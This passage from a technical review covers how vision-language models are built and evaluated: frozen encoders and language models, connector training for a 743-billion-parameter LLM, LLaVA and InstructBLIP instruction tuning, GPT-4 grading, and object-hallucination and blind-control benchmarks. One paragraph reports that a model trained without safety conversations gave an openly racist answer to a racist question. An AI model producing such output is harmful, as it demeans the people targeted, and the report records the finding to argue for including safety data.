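| Trained | 50.1 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 52.3 |

The amount of data could explain the disagreement, since the final EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens in the stage that this experiment examined. The training signal also differs, because EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained in this stage to reproduce a larger model's embeddings, which may reward visual detail that a short written answer doesn't need. Schechter Vera and colleagues describe earlier results for models that generate text as mixed. Gemma 4, which generates text, was pretrained with its image encoders frozen, except for a 12-billion-parameter version that has no separate encoder.

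A developer can also make up for a frozen encoder's weaknesses by adding a second one. Karamcheti and colleagues combined SigLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without text. They joined the two feature vectors for each patch into one longer vector, so the LLM received no extra tokens. This improved results broadly, with gains of 5 to 10% on locating objects and on harder tests such as counting. Combining DINOv2 with CLIP gave no significant overall gain and made the model worse at reading text in images.

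### Freezing the language model

Freezing the LLM can hurt performance more. In the Idefics2 experiments, adapting the pretrained models helped a great deal when visual tokens went into the input sequence, but very little with cross-attention.

But training an LLM on images can damage what it learned from text, as DeepMind found with Flamingo. One remedy is to mix in the original text data. Another is LoRA, which adds small matrices that can be removed to restore the original model. For EmbeddingGemma 2, Schechter Vera and colleagues put a text-only stage before the multimodal ones and found it important for final text quality. The model scored 68.5 on an English text benchmark, slightly below its text-only predecessor's 69.7, but did about ten points better on code.

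Some losses don't appear in the usual image benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes 40,000 text-only conversations with ChatGPT, some of which contain refusals of offensive requests. Removing these conversations didn't significantly change Karamcheti and colleagues' benchmark scores. But without them, a model built on a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training gave an openly racist answer to a racist question. Text data can therefore be worth including even when it doesn't improve visual performance.

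### A connector for a frozen model of 743 billion parameters

A frozen LLM avoids these losses because its answers to text-only prompts can't change. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much visual ability a very large LLM could gain this way. They connected GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, to the image encoder of another model, Kimi K2.6. The encoder, which has about 400 million parameters, also stayed frozen. They trained only an MLP connector with 50 million parameters, about 0.007% as many as the LLM has.

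Training had three steps:

1. **Adapting an existing connector.** Kimi K2.6 already had a connector, but it produced vectors for Kimi's own language model. The researchers looked for a linear map from one model's word embeddings to the other's. If token t has the embedding sₜ in Kimi and gₜ in the new LLM, they chose the matrix W and vector c that minimise Σₜ ‖Wsₜ + c − gₜ‖² over the tokens both vocabularies share. They then merged this map into the connector's last layer, which added no parameters.
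2. **Learning from conversations.** The connector trained on 131,072 conversations about images, written by the newer model Kimi K3. The loss covered only the answers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers turned 16,384 competition maths problems into pictures and asked the model to solve them. The connector learned from rewards for correct answers and for reasoning before answering.

The map in the first step was only a rough start. When Lee and colleagues fitted it for Qwen3 models, the mapped embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.36 to 0.50 with the real ones.

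The last step also corrected a side effect of training on the conversations. Their answers left the space for reasoning empty, so the trained connector made the LLM less likely to reason, although none of the LLM's weights had changed. Visual tokens can evidently influence how an LLM answers as well as supply information about the picture.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model of 550 billion parameters. They tested both models on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, on its harder version MMMU-Pro, and on BLINK, which tests basic visual skills:

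| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored almost 30 points higher on MMMU without seeing the images than BLIP-2, which scored 34.0%, so blind controls are essential. Images helped most when they contained information missing from the question. They raised GLM-5.2's score from 36.7% to 56.7% in accounting but lowered it from 63.3% to 56.7% in art.

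The gains on single-image BLINK tasks were just as uneven. Accuracy rose by 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but by only 4.1 on locating objects. It fell by 14.1 points on judging which of two surfaces is darker.

With several images, GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had used one image at a time. In 44.5% of these cases, the model never gave a readable answer, so the test program picked one at random. The random picks don't fully explain the low score. If they were right at the usual guessing rate, the model's own answers were right only about 42% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images doesn't emerge from single-image training at any model size, but Nemotron's gain of 8.8 points suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

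All the experiments together took about 5,900 GPU-hours, or 244 GPU-days, mostly on H100s, which is modest for models of this size. That total excludes preliminary and failed runs. Training all of GLM-5.2's weights at 16 bytes per weight would require almost 12 terabytes of memory before counting any intermediate results, while the frozen weights need about 1.5 terabytes in 16-bit precision.

### Does a larger frozen model see better?

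The researchers also trained connectors for four sizes of Qwen3, using the same encoder, data and settings each time:

| Frozen LLM | MMMU-Pro | BLINK, one image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 31.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 43.4% | 52.6% |

MMMU-Pro scores stopped rising at 14 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored about 12 points higher, but size may not be the only reason. Their training set-ups differed, and both models could write up to 131,072 tokens per answer, compared with 6,144 for Qwen3. On the single-image BLINK tasks, GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than the largest Qwen3, so a much larger LLM did not improve basic perception.

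Because GLM-5.2 and Nemotron had nearly identical MMMU-Pro scores, Lee and colleagues argue that the limit lies in the task, not the LLM. Other results contradict this. Their own connector for the newer GLM-5.3 reached 62.9%, up from 41.9% without images, although the test settings were somewhat different. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a score of 76.9% for the 31-billion-parameter version, whose encoder was also frozen during pretraining but whose language model learned from images. The comparison isn't controlled, since the encoders and the data also differ. Still, a gap of 20 points in favour of a model less than a twentieth the size suggests that freezing the LLM lowers performance considerably.

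### What the connector alone could learn

To see whether the connector was too small to do better, Lee and colleagues trained it further on one visual skill at a time, with 1,000 examples for each. They combined the pictures for each question into a single image and compared the probabilities of the answer options, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

| Skill | Before | After |
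|---|---|---|
| Finding the same point in two pictures | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| Judging visual similarity | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| Matching art styles | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| Finding matching parts of similar objects | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| Locating objects | 47.5% | 63.1% |
| Finding parts with the same function | 23.8% | 33.8% |
| Comparing surface brightness | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Solving jigsaws | 50.7% | 56.7% |
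| Counting | 40.0% | 45.8% |

The four largest gains were all on tasks that involve comparing pictures, which GLM-5.2 could barely do after the original training. The connector had evidently lacked suitable examples more than capacity. Training on one skill never lowered the average on the remaining 13 BLINK tasks by more than 0.2 points. However, each result comes from a single run, and not every gain held up on other data. On a separate test of finding parts with the same function, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.4%.

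Model size made little difference to most of these skills. After the same training, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 53.5% on finding the same point in two pictures, close to GLM-5.2's 56.4%. GLM-5.2 had a clearer lead on matching parts of similar objects, 40.3% to 28.1%.

Measurements inside GLM-5.2 help explain why the encoder and connector matter so much. A linear classifier could already separate an object from its background using the connector's output, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. Yet the visual tokens were no closer to word embeddings than random vectors were, so the connector doesn't work by translating patches into words. The average visual token and the average text token started out almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 that rose to 0.91 by the last layer.

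## LLaVA and InstructBLIP: training on instructions about images (2023)

BLIP-2 learned about images almost entirely from captions, and a model trained that way tends to describe the picture whatever the user asks. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed BLIP-2 a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi and asked what was unusual. It answered "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". When they asked it to explain a joke in which chicken nuggets form a map of the world, it repeated the text printed on the picture.

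Captions don't show a model that two requests about the same picture can need different answers. Developers of text-only models had addressed a similar problem with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on plain-language requests paired with the desired answers. In 2023 two groups extended this to images. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on new examples written by a language model, while Salesforce trained InstructBLIP mostly on existing datasets rewritten as instructions.

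### How a text-only model wrote LLaVA's data

Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write questions and answers about COCO photographs. They gave GPT-4 each photograph's captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each one, but not the photograph itself. They instructed it to answer as if it could see the image and to ask only questions with definite answers. The only new human annotations were a few examples the researchers wrote by hand to guide GPT-4.

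One photograph shows people loading a car in a garage. Its five captions include "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." The list has 12 boxes, such as

person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]

The numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height, so this person stands right of centre. From this text, GPT-4 wrote three kinds of training data:

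| Kind | Items in the dataset | What GPT-4 wrote for the garage photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 58,000 | Three short questions with answers, including where the vehicle is parked (underground, probably in a public garage) |
| Detailed description | 23,000 | Three paragraphs on the people, their bags and the other cars |
| Complex reasoning | 77,000 | A question about the challenges these people face, with an answer about fitting everything in while keeping the driver's view clear |

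Each training example contains the photograph, the question and the answer, but not the captions and bounding boxes that GPT-4 worked from. LLaVA therefore has to learn to extract that information from the pixels.

### LLaVA's two training stages

LLaVA uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder and Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, as its LLM. The connector is a single matrix, W, which turns each of the encoder's patch features into one visual token. Training has two stages:

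1. **Connecting the models.** Only W learns, while the encoder and the LLM stay frozen. The data are 595,000 captioned web images, each with a randomly chosen request for a brief description. Liu and colleagues selected the captions to cover many different noun phrases, with a limit on the common ones.
2. **Instruction tuning.** W and the LLM both learn from the 158,000 items written by GPT-4, while the encoder stays frozen.

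The loss covers only the answers, so LLaVA isn't trained to write the questions. The first training stage took about 4 hours and the second about 10, on eight A100 GPUs.

Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, from 90.9% to 85.8%. Karamcheti and colleagues later found that skipping it did no harm with LLaVA-1.5's data. The difference may be due to the amount of data available to train a new connector, since ScienceQA has fewer than 13,000 training questions and LLaVA-1.5's instruction data has 665,000 items.

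### What each kind of data contributed

To compare mixtures of the data, Liu and colleagues wrote 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs with the same GPT-4 procedure. A text-only GPT-4 then rated each of LLaVA's answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It also rated reference answers that GPT-4 had written from the captions and boxes. The scores give LLaVA's ratings as a percentage of the reference ratings:

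| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

The version in the last row went through only the first stage, so it had learned little beyond captioning pictures. Training on conversations alone more than tripled its score. Adding a small share of the other two kinds of data raised the score by almost seven more points and also improved conversation.

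The test has only 30 pictures, its questions resemble the training data, and the judge never sees the photographs. The gap of more than 50 points between captions alone and any of the instruction mixtures is too large for these problems to explain, but the test can't support much finer distinctions.

### InstructBLIP: 26 datasets as instructions

Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, collected 26 public datasets covering 11 kinds of task. They trained the model on 13 of them, including LLaVA's instruction data, and held out the other 13 for testing. Four kinds of task, including answering questions about videos, appeared only in the held-out datasets, so they tested whether the model could do kinds of task it hadn't been trained on.

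The researchers wrote 10 to 15 templates for each task. A captioning example might begin "Write a short description for the image", and a template for a question-answering dataset could also give the model an answer and ask for the question. For datasets with brief answers, some templates include words such as "short" or "briefly" so that the model doesn't learn to answer every prompt briefly.

InstructBLIP starts from a trained BLIP-2 and updates only the Q-Former. BLIP-2's Q-Former extracts the same 32 vectors from a picture regardless of the request. In InstructBLIP it also reads the instruction, whose words interact with the queries through self-attention before the queries collect information from the image. Choraria, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding*, summarise the design in a formula. For an image i, an instruction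 p and learned queries t, the output is

LLM([Q(t, v(i), p), p])

where v is the image encoder, Q is the Q-Former and the square brackets join two sequences. The instruction appears twice because it affects both which visual information reaches the LLM and what the LLM does with it. For a question about the colour of an umbrella, for example, the queries can concentrate on the umbrella and ignore the street.

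The training sets differ greatly in size. OCR-VQA, which involves reading text in images, has about 800,000 training items, while OKVQA has 9,000. Dai and colleagues draw from dataset d, of size S_d, with probability

p_d = √S_d / Σⱼ √Sⱼ

If datasets were sampled in proportion to their size, the model would see OCR-VQA 89 times as often as OKVQA. Using the square root of size reduces this to about nine times, before some manual adjustments. If both were sampled equally, the model would repeat OKVQA's few questions until it overfitted to them.

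Removing either technique lowered the scores. These results are for the version with FlanT5-XL on held-out datasets:

| Test | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Q-Former can't read the instruction | No balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 44.0% | 48.4% | 45.9% | 46.8% |
| ScienceQA, questions with images | 54.9% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| IconQA, abstract diagrams | 45.5% | 50.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |
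| VizWiz | 29.8% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 31.8% |
| iVQA, videos | 40.4% | 53.1% | 47.5% | 51.1% |

Letting the Q-Former read the instruction mattered more than balanced sampling on every test in the table. When the Q-Former didn't read the instruction, InstructBLIP did worse than BLIP-2 on VizWiz and barely better on IconQA. With Vicuna as the LLM, the iVQA score dropped even more, from 52.2% to 36.8%.

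Dai and colleagues report record zero-shot results for InstructBLIP on all 13 held-out datasets, but in their own results BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL did better on one of them, a test of spatial relations, scoring 68.2% to the best InstructBLIP model's 65.6%.

### Instructions or just more tasks?

InstructBLIP's gains might have come simply from training on more tasks. Dai and colleagues checked this by training BLIP-2 on the same datasets with the same settings but no instructions. One version received only each dataset's original inputs, such as a bare question, while another also received a tag naming the task and dataset. They then tested both versions with instructions. They also tested the tagged version with the task name instead.

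All the methods did about equally well on the datasets used for training. On eight held-out datasets, instruction tuning was clearly better, and the versions trained without instructions only matched the original BLIP-2. InstructBLIP's gains on new datasets therefore came from phrasing the tasks as instructions rather than from practice on many tasks.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the version trained without tags, because it saw instructions for the first time during the test. The tagged version avoided this problem when it was given task names, but it still did not improve on BLIP-2, probably because a name like "visual reasoning" gives a model much less information about an unfamiliar task than a request to judge whether a statement about the image is true or false. An LLM can interpret such a request using what it learned from text.

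### LLaVA-1.5: stating the form of the answer

The two models had opposite weaknesses. LLaVA wrote fluent explanations but did poorly on tests that expect one-word answers, and it tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. InstructBLIP was better at short answers but could give them when a user wanted more. For example, it replied "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether the photograph of the man ironing was unusual.

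In their paper on LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues identify two causes of InstructBLIP's tendency to answer briefly. A prompt of the form "Q: … A: …" doesn't indicate how long the answer should be, so a model trained on many short answers learns to answer every question briefly. InstructBLIP's frozen LLM makes this worse, because the Q-Former's 32 visual tokens then have to control the length of the answer as well as describe the picture.

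Dai and colleagues consider InstructBLIP's brevity an advantage. When a user asks who painted the Mona Lisa, InstructBLIP gives the painter's name, while LLaVA writes a paragraph about the painting's smile and where it hangs.

LLaVA-1.5 trains its LLM and adds one sentence to questions that need a short answer: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Similar sentences ask for the letter of an option or a one-sentence caption. The table shows how its scores changed as Liu and colleagues added one improvement after another. MME consists of yes-or-no questions and has a maximum score of 2,000, while MM-Vet tests open-ended conversation:

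| Added at each step | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Questions from VQAv2 | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| Sentence stating the answer format | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |
| MLP connector | 1,355.2 | 27.8 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge or reading | 1,377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about parts of the image | 1,426.5 | 30.8 |
| Images of 336 by 336 pixels | 1,450.0 | 30.3 |
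| Questions from GQA | 1,469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations | 1,510.7 | 31.1 |
| LLM with 13 billion parameters | 1,531.3 | 36.1 |

Adding short-answer questions produced most of the improvement on MME. The sentence about the format raised the MME score further but lowered the MM-Vet score by 1.4 points, so it didn't immediately fix the balance between short and long answers. The larger LLM produced the biggest gain in conversation.

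LLaVA-1.5 also followed format instructions that were absent from its training, so a user could specify both the task and the form of the answer in ordinary text. Some VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, and the correct response to these is "Unanswerable". Telling the model to use this word when it lacked information raised its accuracy on those questions from 11.1% to 67.8%. It could also return the details of a driving licence as structured data, with a few errors.

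LLaVA-1.5 achieved its results with far less image data than its rivals. The comparison below includes Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat, and all three models use LLMs with about 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Captioned images | Instruction data | VQAv2 | VizWiz | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 129 million | 1.2 million | not reported | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.4 billion | 50 million | 78.2% | 38.9% | 61.5% |
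| LLaVA-1.5 | 558,000 | 665,000 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 58.2% |

Some of the lead on VizWiz presumably comes from the sentence about unanswerable questions. Qwen-VL-Chat was better at reading text, perhaps because it processes larger images and was trained on TextVQA. All three models started from pretrained image encoders, so the hundreds of millions of additional captions evidently helped InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat little on these tests.

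LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when trained on a random half of its instruction data. Researchers still use the full set of 665,000 items to test methods for choosing the most useful training examples. *DICS* (2026), for example, uses it alongside a newer collection of 6 million.

### Errors from a writer that couldn't see

GPT-4 could make mistakes wherever the captions and boxes were incomplete or wrong. For example, the list for the garage photograph includes a backpack and a suitcase with almost identical boxes, whose edges differ by at most 0.3% of the picture's width or height. They are probably one bag that COCO's annotators labelled twice. GPT-4 counted it as both, so its description mentions two backpacks and two suitcases. Training on such a description teaches LLaVA to report a bag that isn't there.

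A more complete description of the image should reduce such errors. *SVIT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used photographs from Visual Genome, in which people had described an average of 42 regions per picture. A text-only GPT-4 wrote 4.2 million items from these descriptions, object boxes and any COCO captions. The researchers checked the items for 20 images and judged that about 5% of the questions could have had a better answer. Some errors came from the human annotations, such as a caption that counted three men where there were two. In others, GPT-4 got an object's position wrong or gave an evasive answer.

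When OpenAI released GPT-4V, which accepts images, the writer could look at the picture too. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, gave it 110,000 COCO photographs with their object boxes and collected 220,000 conversations and descriptions. They then retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the new conversations in place of LLaVA's original data:

| Test, 13-billion-parameter LLM | Original data | Data from GPT-4V |
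|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's test on varied images | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| MM-Vet | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| VQAv2 | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| GQA | 63.3% | 63.8% |
| TextVQA | 61.3% | 62.1% |
| ScienceQA, questions with images | 71.6% | 69.0% |
| VizWiz | 53.6% | 51.4% |

The new data helped most with open-ended answers, which the first two tests measure. On the five short-answer tests, three scores rose by less than a point and two fell by more than two points. With the 7-billion-parameter LLM, four of the five rose and TextVQA fell. The experiment changed both the model that wrote the data and whether that model had access to the image, so GPT-4V's style or general ability could account for part of the gain.

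### Instruction data in 2025 and 2026

Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) argue in *Molmo and PixMo* that a model trained on answers from models like GPT-4V is effectively a distilled copy of a closed one, and that it teaches open researchers little about how to build such a system from scratch. Their group at the Allen Institute for AI therefore created PixMo, a collection of datasets made without any outside vision-language model.

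Deitke and colleagues had people describe images aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, because people asked to type long descriptions tend to mention only a few prominent things and may paste in text from a chatbot. A text-only LLM tidied the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO. The recordings also proved that a person had produced the description.

PixMo again used a text-only LLM that couldn't see the images, but gave it much better information about them. For one dataset, the LLM wrote 214,000 questions and answers from the long captions. For another, it wrote code that draws charts, tables and documents, then wrote 2.3 million questions and answers from the code. The code specifies every number in a chart, so the LLM doesn't have to estimate them. For a third, people asked their own questions about pictures, an LLM drafted answers from a machine-written caption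 and any text detected in the image, and the people sent wrong answers back for revision.

Molmo was trained on this data and on older datasets with short answers. Each question from the older datasets begins with a tag such as "vqa2:", so the model uses that dataset's terse style only when a prompt includes the tag. InstructBLIP's experiments had shown that tags do little to help skills transfer to new tasks, but Molmo uses them only to keep the terse styles out of ordinary conversations.

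Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, extended the approach to videos and sets of images with nine new datasets. The full fine-tuning mixture has about 9 million examples, and the video captions average 924 words. People wrote 140,000 questions about videos and corrected answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drafted from captions, without access to the videos. Molmo2 therefore doesn't learn from closed models' interpretations of images or videos, but a closed model still supplied some of the wording in its training data.

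Other open projects emphasize scale more. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a release of 85 million images with machine-written captions and 22 million instruction examples, along with the code and the trained models. After a first stage like LLaVA's, training updates every part of the model, including the image encoder. The compute budget for training was $16,000. The 8-billion-parameter version beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 benchmarks, though its newer LLM, Qwen3, probably helped.

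Developers now combine these collections. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists 24.8 million examples from a dataset called Innovator-VL Instruct, 7.2 million from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and smaller numbers from PixMo and Molmo2. The Innovator-VL share alone is more than 150 times the size of LLaVA's original dataset. Some models with public weights come without all their training data. Microsoft released the weights and fine-tuning code of a 15-billion-parameter model in March 2026, but it promises only part of the training data in the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026).

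## What instruction tuning changed in open-ended reasoning

Instruction tuning can improve a model's answers to open-ended questions by making it better at answering in the form the user wants, at reasoning in text, or at recognizing what is in the picture. A single answer often depends on all three. Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA a picture of a fridge containing yogurt and a box of strawberries, and asked whether the fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes. The answer had the right form and was a plausible guess, but the picture didn't support it.

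### Where LLaVA improved on BLIP-2

The fridge question comes from LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), which has 60 questions about 24 varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches. As in Liu and colleagues' test on COCO photographs, the score compares GPT-4's rating of the model's answer with its rating of a reference answer, which a text-only GPT-4 writes here from a detailed description of the image. OpenFlamingo is an open imitation of Flamingo:

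| Model | Conversation | Detailed description | Complex reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 19.3 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 32.9 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA | 57.3 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 |

LLaVA and BLIP-2 scored almost the same on conversation, and LLaVA's lead came from questions that call for a long description or an explanation. If that lead were simply due to much better visual perception, LLaVA should also have scored clearly higher on conversation.

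Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MM-Vet*, found a similar pattern with 218 questions about 200 images. They labelled each question with the abilities it requires. To predict what a girl will write on a blackboard, for example, a model has to find the right girl, read the sum on the board and solve it. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Recognition | Reading text | Knowledge | Longer answers | Total |
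|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, 12 billion parameters | 27.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 22.4 |
| InstructBLIP, 8 billion | 32.4 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 18.2 | 26.2 |
| InstructBLIP, 14 billion | 30.8 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 30.9 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

LLaVA scored almost four times as high as BLIP-2 on questions that need a longer answer, but only 3.4 points higher on recognition. The larger InstructBLIP did little better than BLIP-2 on the longer answers, which is consistent with its tendency to reply briefly. LLaVA was also much better than BLIP-2 at reading text. This could be due to its connector, which passes every image patch to the language model instead of the 32 vectors BLIP-2 uses, as well as to its instruction data.

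### What a grade from GPT-4 measures

MM-Vet's grader receives the question, a written reference answer, the model's answer and seven graded examples. It gives a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If an equation has the solutions −1 and −5 and the model names only one, the mark is 0.5. The total is the average mark multiplied by 100.

This lets researchers grade an essay and a one-word answer on the same scale. But the grader in both tests isn't given the image, so it can miss an invented detail that the reference doesn't contradict. LLaVA-Bench also has GPT-4 rate helpfulness and level of detail, which puts BLIP-2's short captions at a disadvantage. LLaVA was trained on answers written by GPT-4, so its style probably resembles both the reference answers and the answers the grader rates highly.

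The grades are at least consistent. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same LLaVA answers three times, the overall score varied by about 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues graded every MM-Vet answer five times and found similarly little variation. The small number of questions is a larger source of uncertainty. For a score near 25 on 218 questions, the standard error can be as high as three points, so LLaVA's four-point lead over BLIP-2 in total score is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap in longer answers is much harder to explain by chance.

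A successor, *MM-Vet v2* (2024), added questions about sequences of images and text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 71.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 71.0. The best model with public weights, InternVL2-Llama3-76B, scored 68.4. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the questions differ.

### Invented objects

A fluent description can mention things that aren't in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) measured it in captions of COCO photographs. When they asked LLaVA for a short caption, 32.7% of its captions mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for a brief description. The share was below 4% for InstructBLIP and 8.8% for the older BLIP.

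Longer captions leave more room for mistakes, and LLaVA's averaged 64 and 91 words for the two prompts, compared with about eight for InstructBLIP. But length doesn't fully explain the mistakes, because MiniGPT-4 produced longer descriptions than LLaVA, and half as many of them mentioned objects that weren't in the image. MiniGPT-4 connects BLIP-2's Q-Former to Vicuna.

Because caption scores depended so much on the prompt, Li and colleagues built a test called POPE from yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" It uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

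- **Random:** any object that isn't in the picture.
- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork when there is a dining table.

The table compares the easiest and hardest versions. The "false yes" columns, calculated from the published results, show how often a model said that an absent object was present:

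| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | False yes, random | False yes, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 50.8% | 91% | 98% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 66.6% | 27% | 50% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 74.4% | 16% | 45% |

LLaVA answered yes to nearly everything, so its accuracy was close to the 50% that a model would get by ignoring the picture. InstructBLIP did much better, but it still answered yes for almost half of the absent objects that would have fitted the scene. The objects that models invented in captions also tended to be common in the data. For four models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, roughly half were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 categories.

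The first LLaVA's low POPE score reflects how it answered more than what its image encoder captured. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) gives scores of 50.1 for LLaVA and 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5, although both used the same CLIP encoder and image size. LLaVA-1.5 had a better connector and had trained on many questions with short answers. A model can therefore stop saying yes to everything without a better image encoder.

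POPE is also a narrow test. MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on a version of POPE built from photographs in the A-OKVQA dataset, but scored only 38.7% on A-OKVQA's own questions, compared with LLaVA's 50.5%. Those questions require outside knowledge. Researchers still use POPE to test methods for detecting hallucinations, as in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

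### Questions that don't need the picture

A model can also answer correctly from the text of the question alone. On ScienceQA questions with images, text-only GPT-4 scored 70.8%, while LLaVA, which also received the images, scored 88.0%. When Liu and colleagues had text-only GPT-4 choose between its own answer and LLaVA's, accuracy rose to 89.0%, because some of the questions could be solved without the image.

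The same problem affects MMMU, the set of university-level questions that became a standard test of visual reasoning. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, state that 42.9% of its questions can be answered without the image. The figure comes from the research behind MMStar, where it is the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro without images, so it includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives

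k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Guessing gets 26.4% of the answers right, so Gemini Pro's score of 42.9% means it could work out about 22% of the answers from the text.

Two benchmarks from 2024 try to remove such questions. MMStar has 1,500 questions that people checked to make sure the image was necessary. MMMU-Pro drops the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer and offers up to ten options instead of four, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. One version also puts the question inside the image.

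Filtering a benchmark works only against the models used to filter it. By the same formula, the blind (text-only) scores Lee and colleagues measured in 2026 imply that GLM-5.2 could work out about half of MMMU's answers and a third of MMMU-Pro's from the text. Some newer models, such as Gemma 4, score much higher with images, but nobody can tell how much of such a score depends on vision without a blind control.

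Vision-language models can answer from memory even when the answer depends on the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and on versions with altered visual evidence. Many models gave the same answer to both, so a high score on the originals may mean only that a model remembers what people usually say about a famous illusion.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

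*Eyes Wide Shut?* also introduced MMVP, a test of whether weaknesses in the image encoder carry over to the models built on it. The researchers searched ImageNet and a set of LAION images for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are clearly different images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings. A pair qualified if the cosine similarity was above 0.95 between its CLIP embeddings and below 0.6 between its embeddings from DINOv2, the encoder trained without text. They then looked for the difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

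The test has 150 pairs of pictures, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the question correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right, and the original LLaVA got 6.0%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

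LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, up from 6.0% for the first LLaVA, but the rise isn't evidence of better vision because the higher score is still no better than guessing. A model that gives the same answer to both pictures fails every pair, so the first LLaVA's strong preference for certain answers would push its score below the guessing rate. LLaVA-1.5 had less of this bias.

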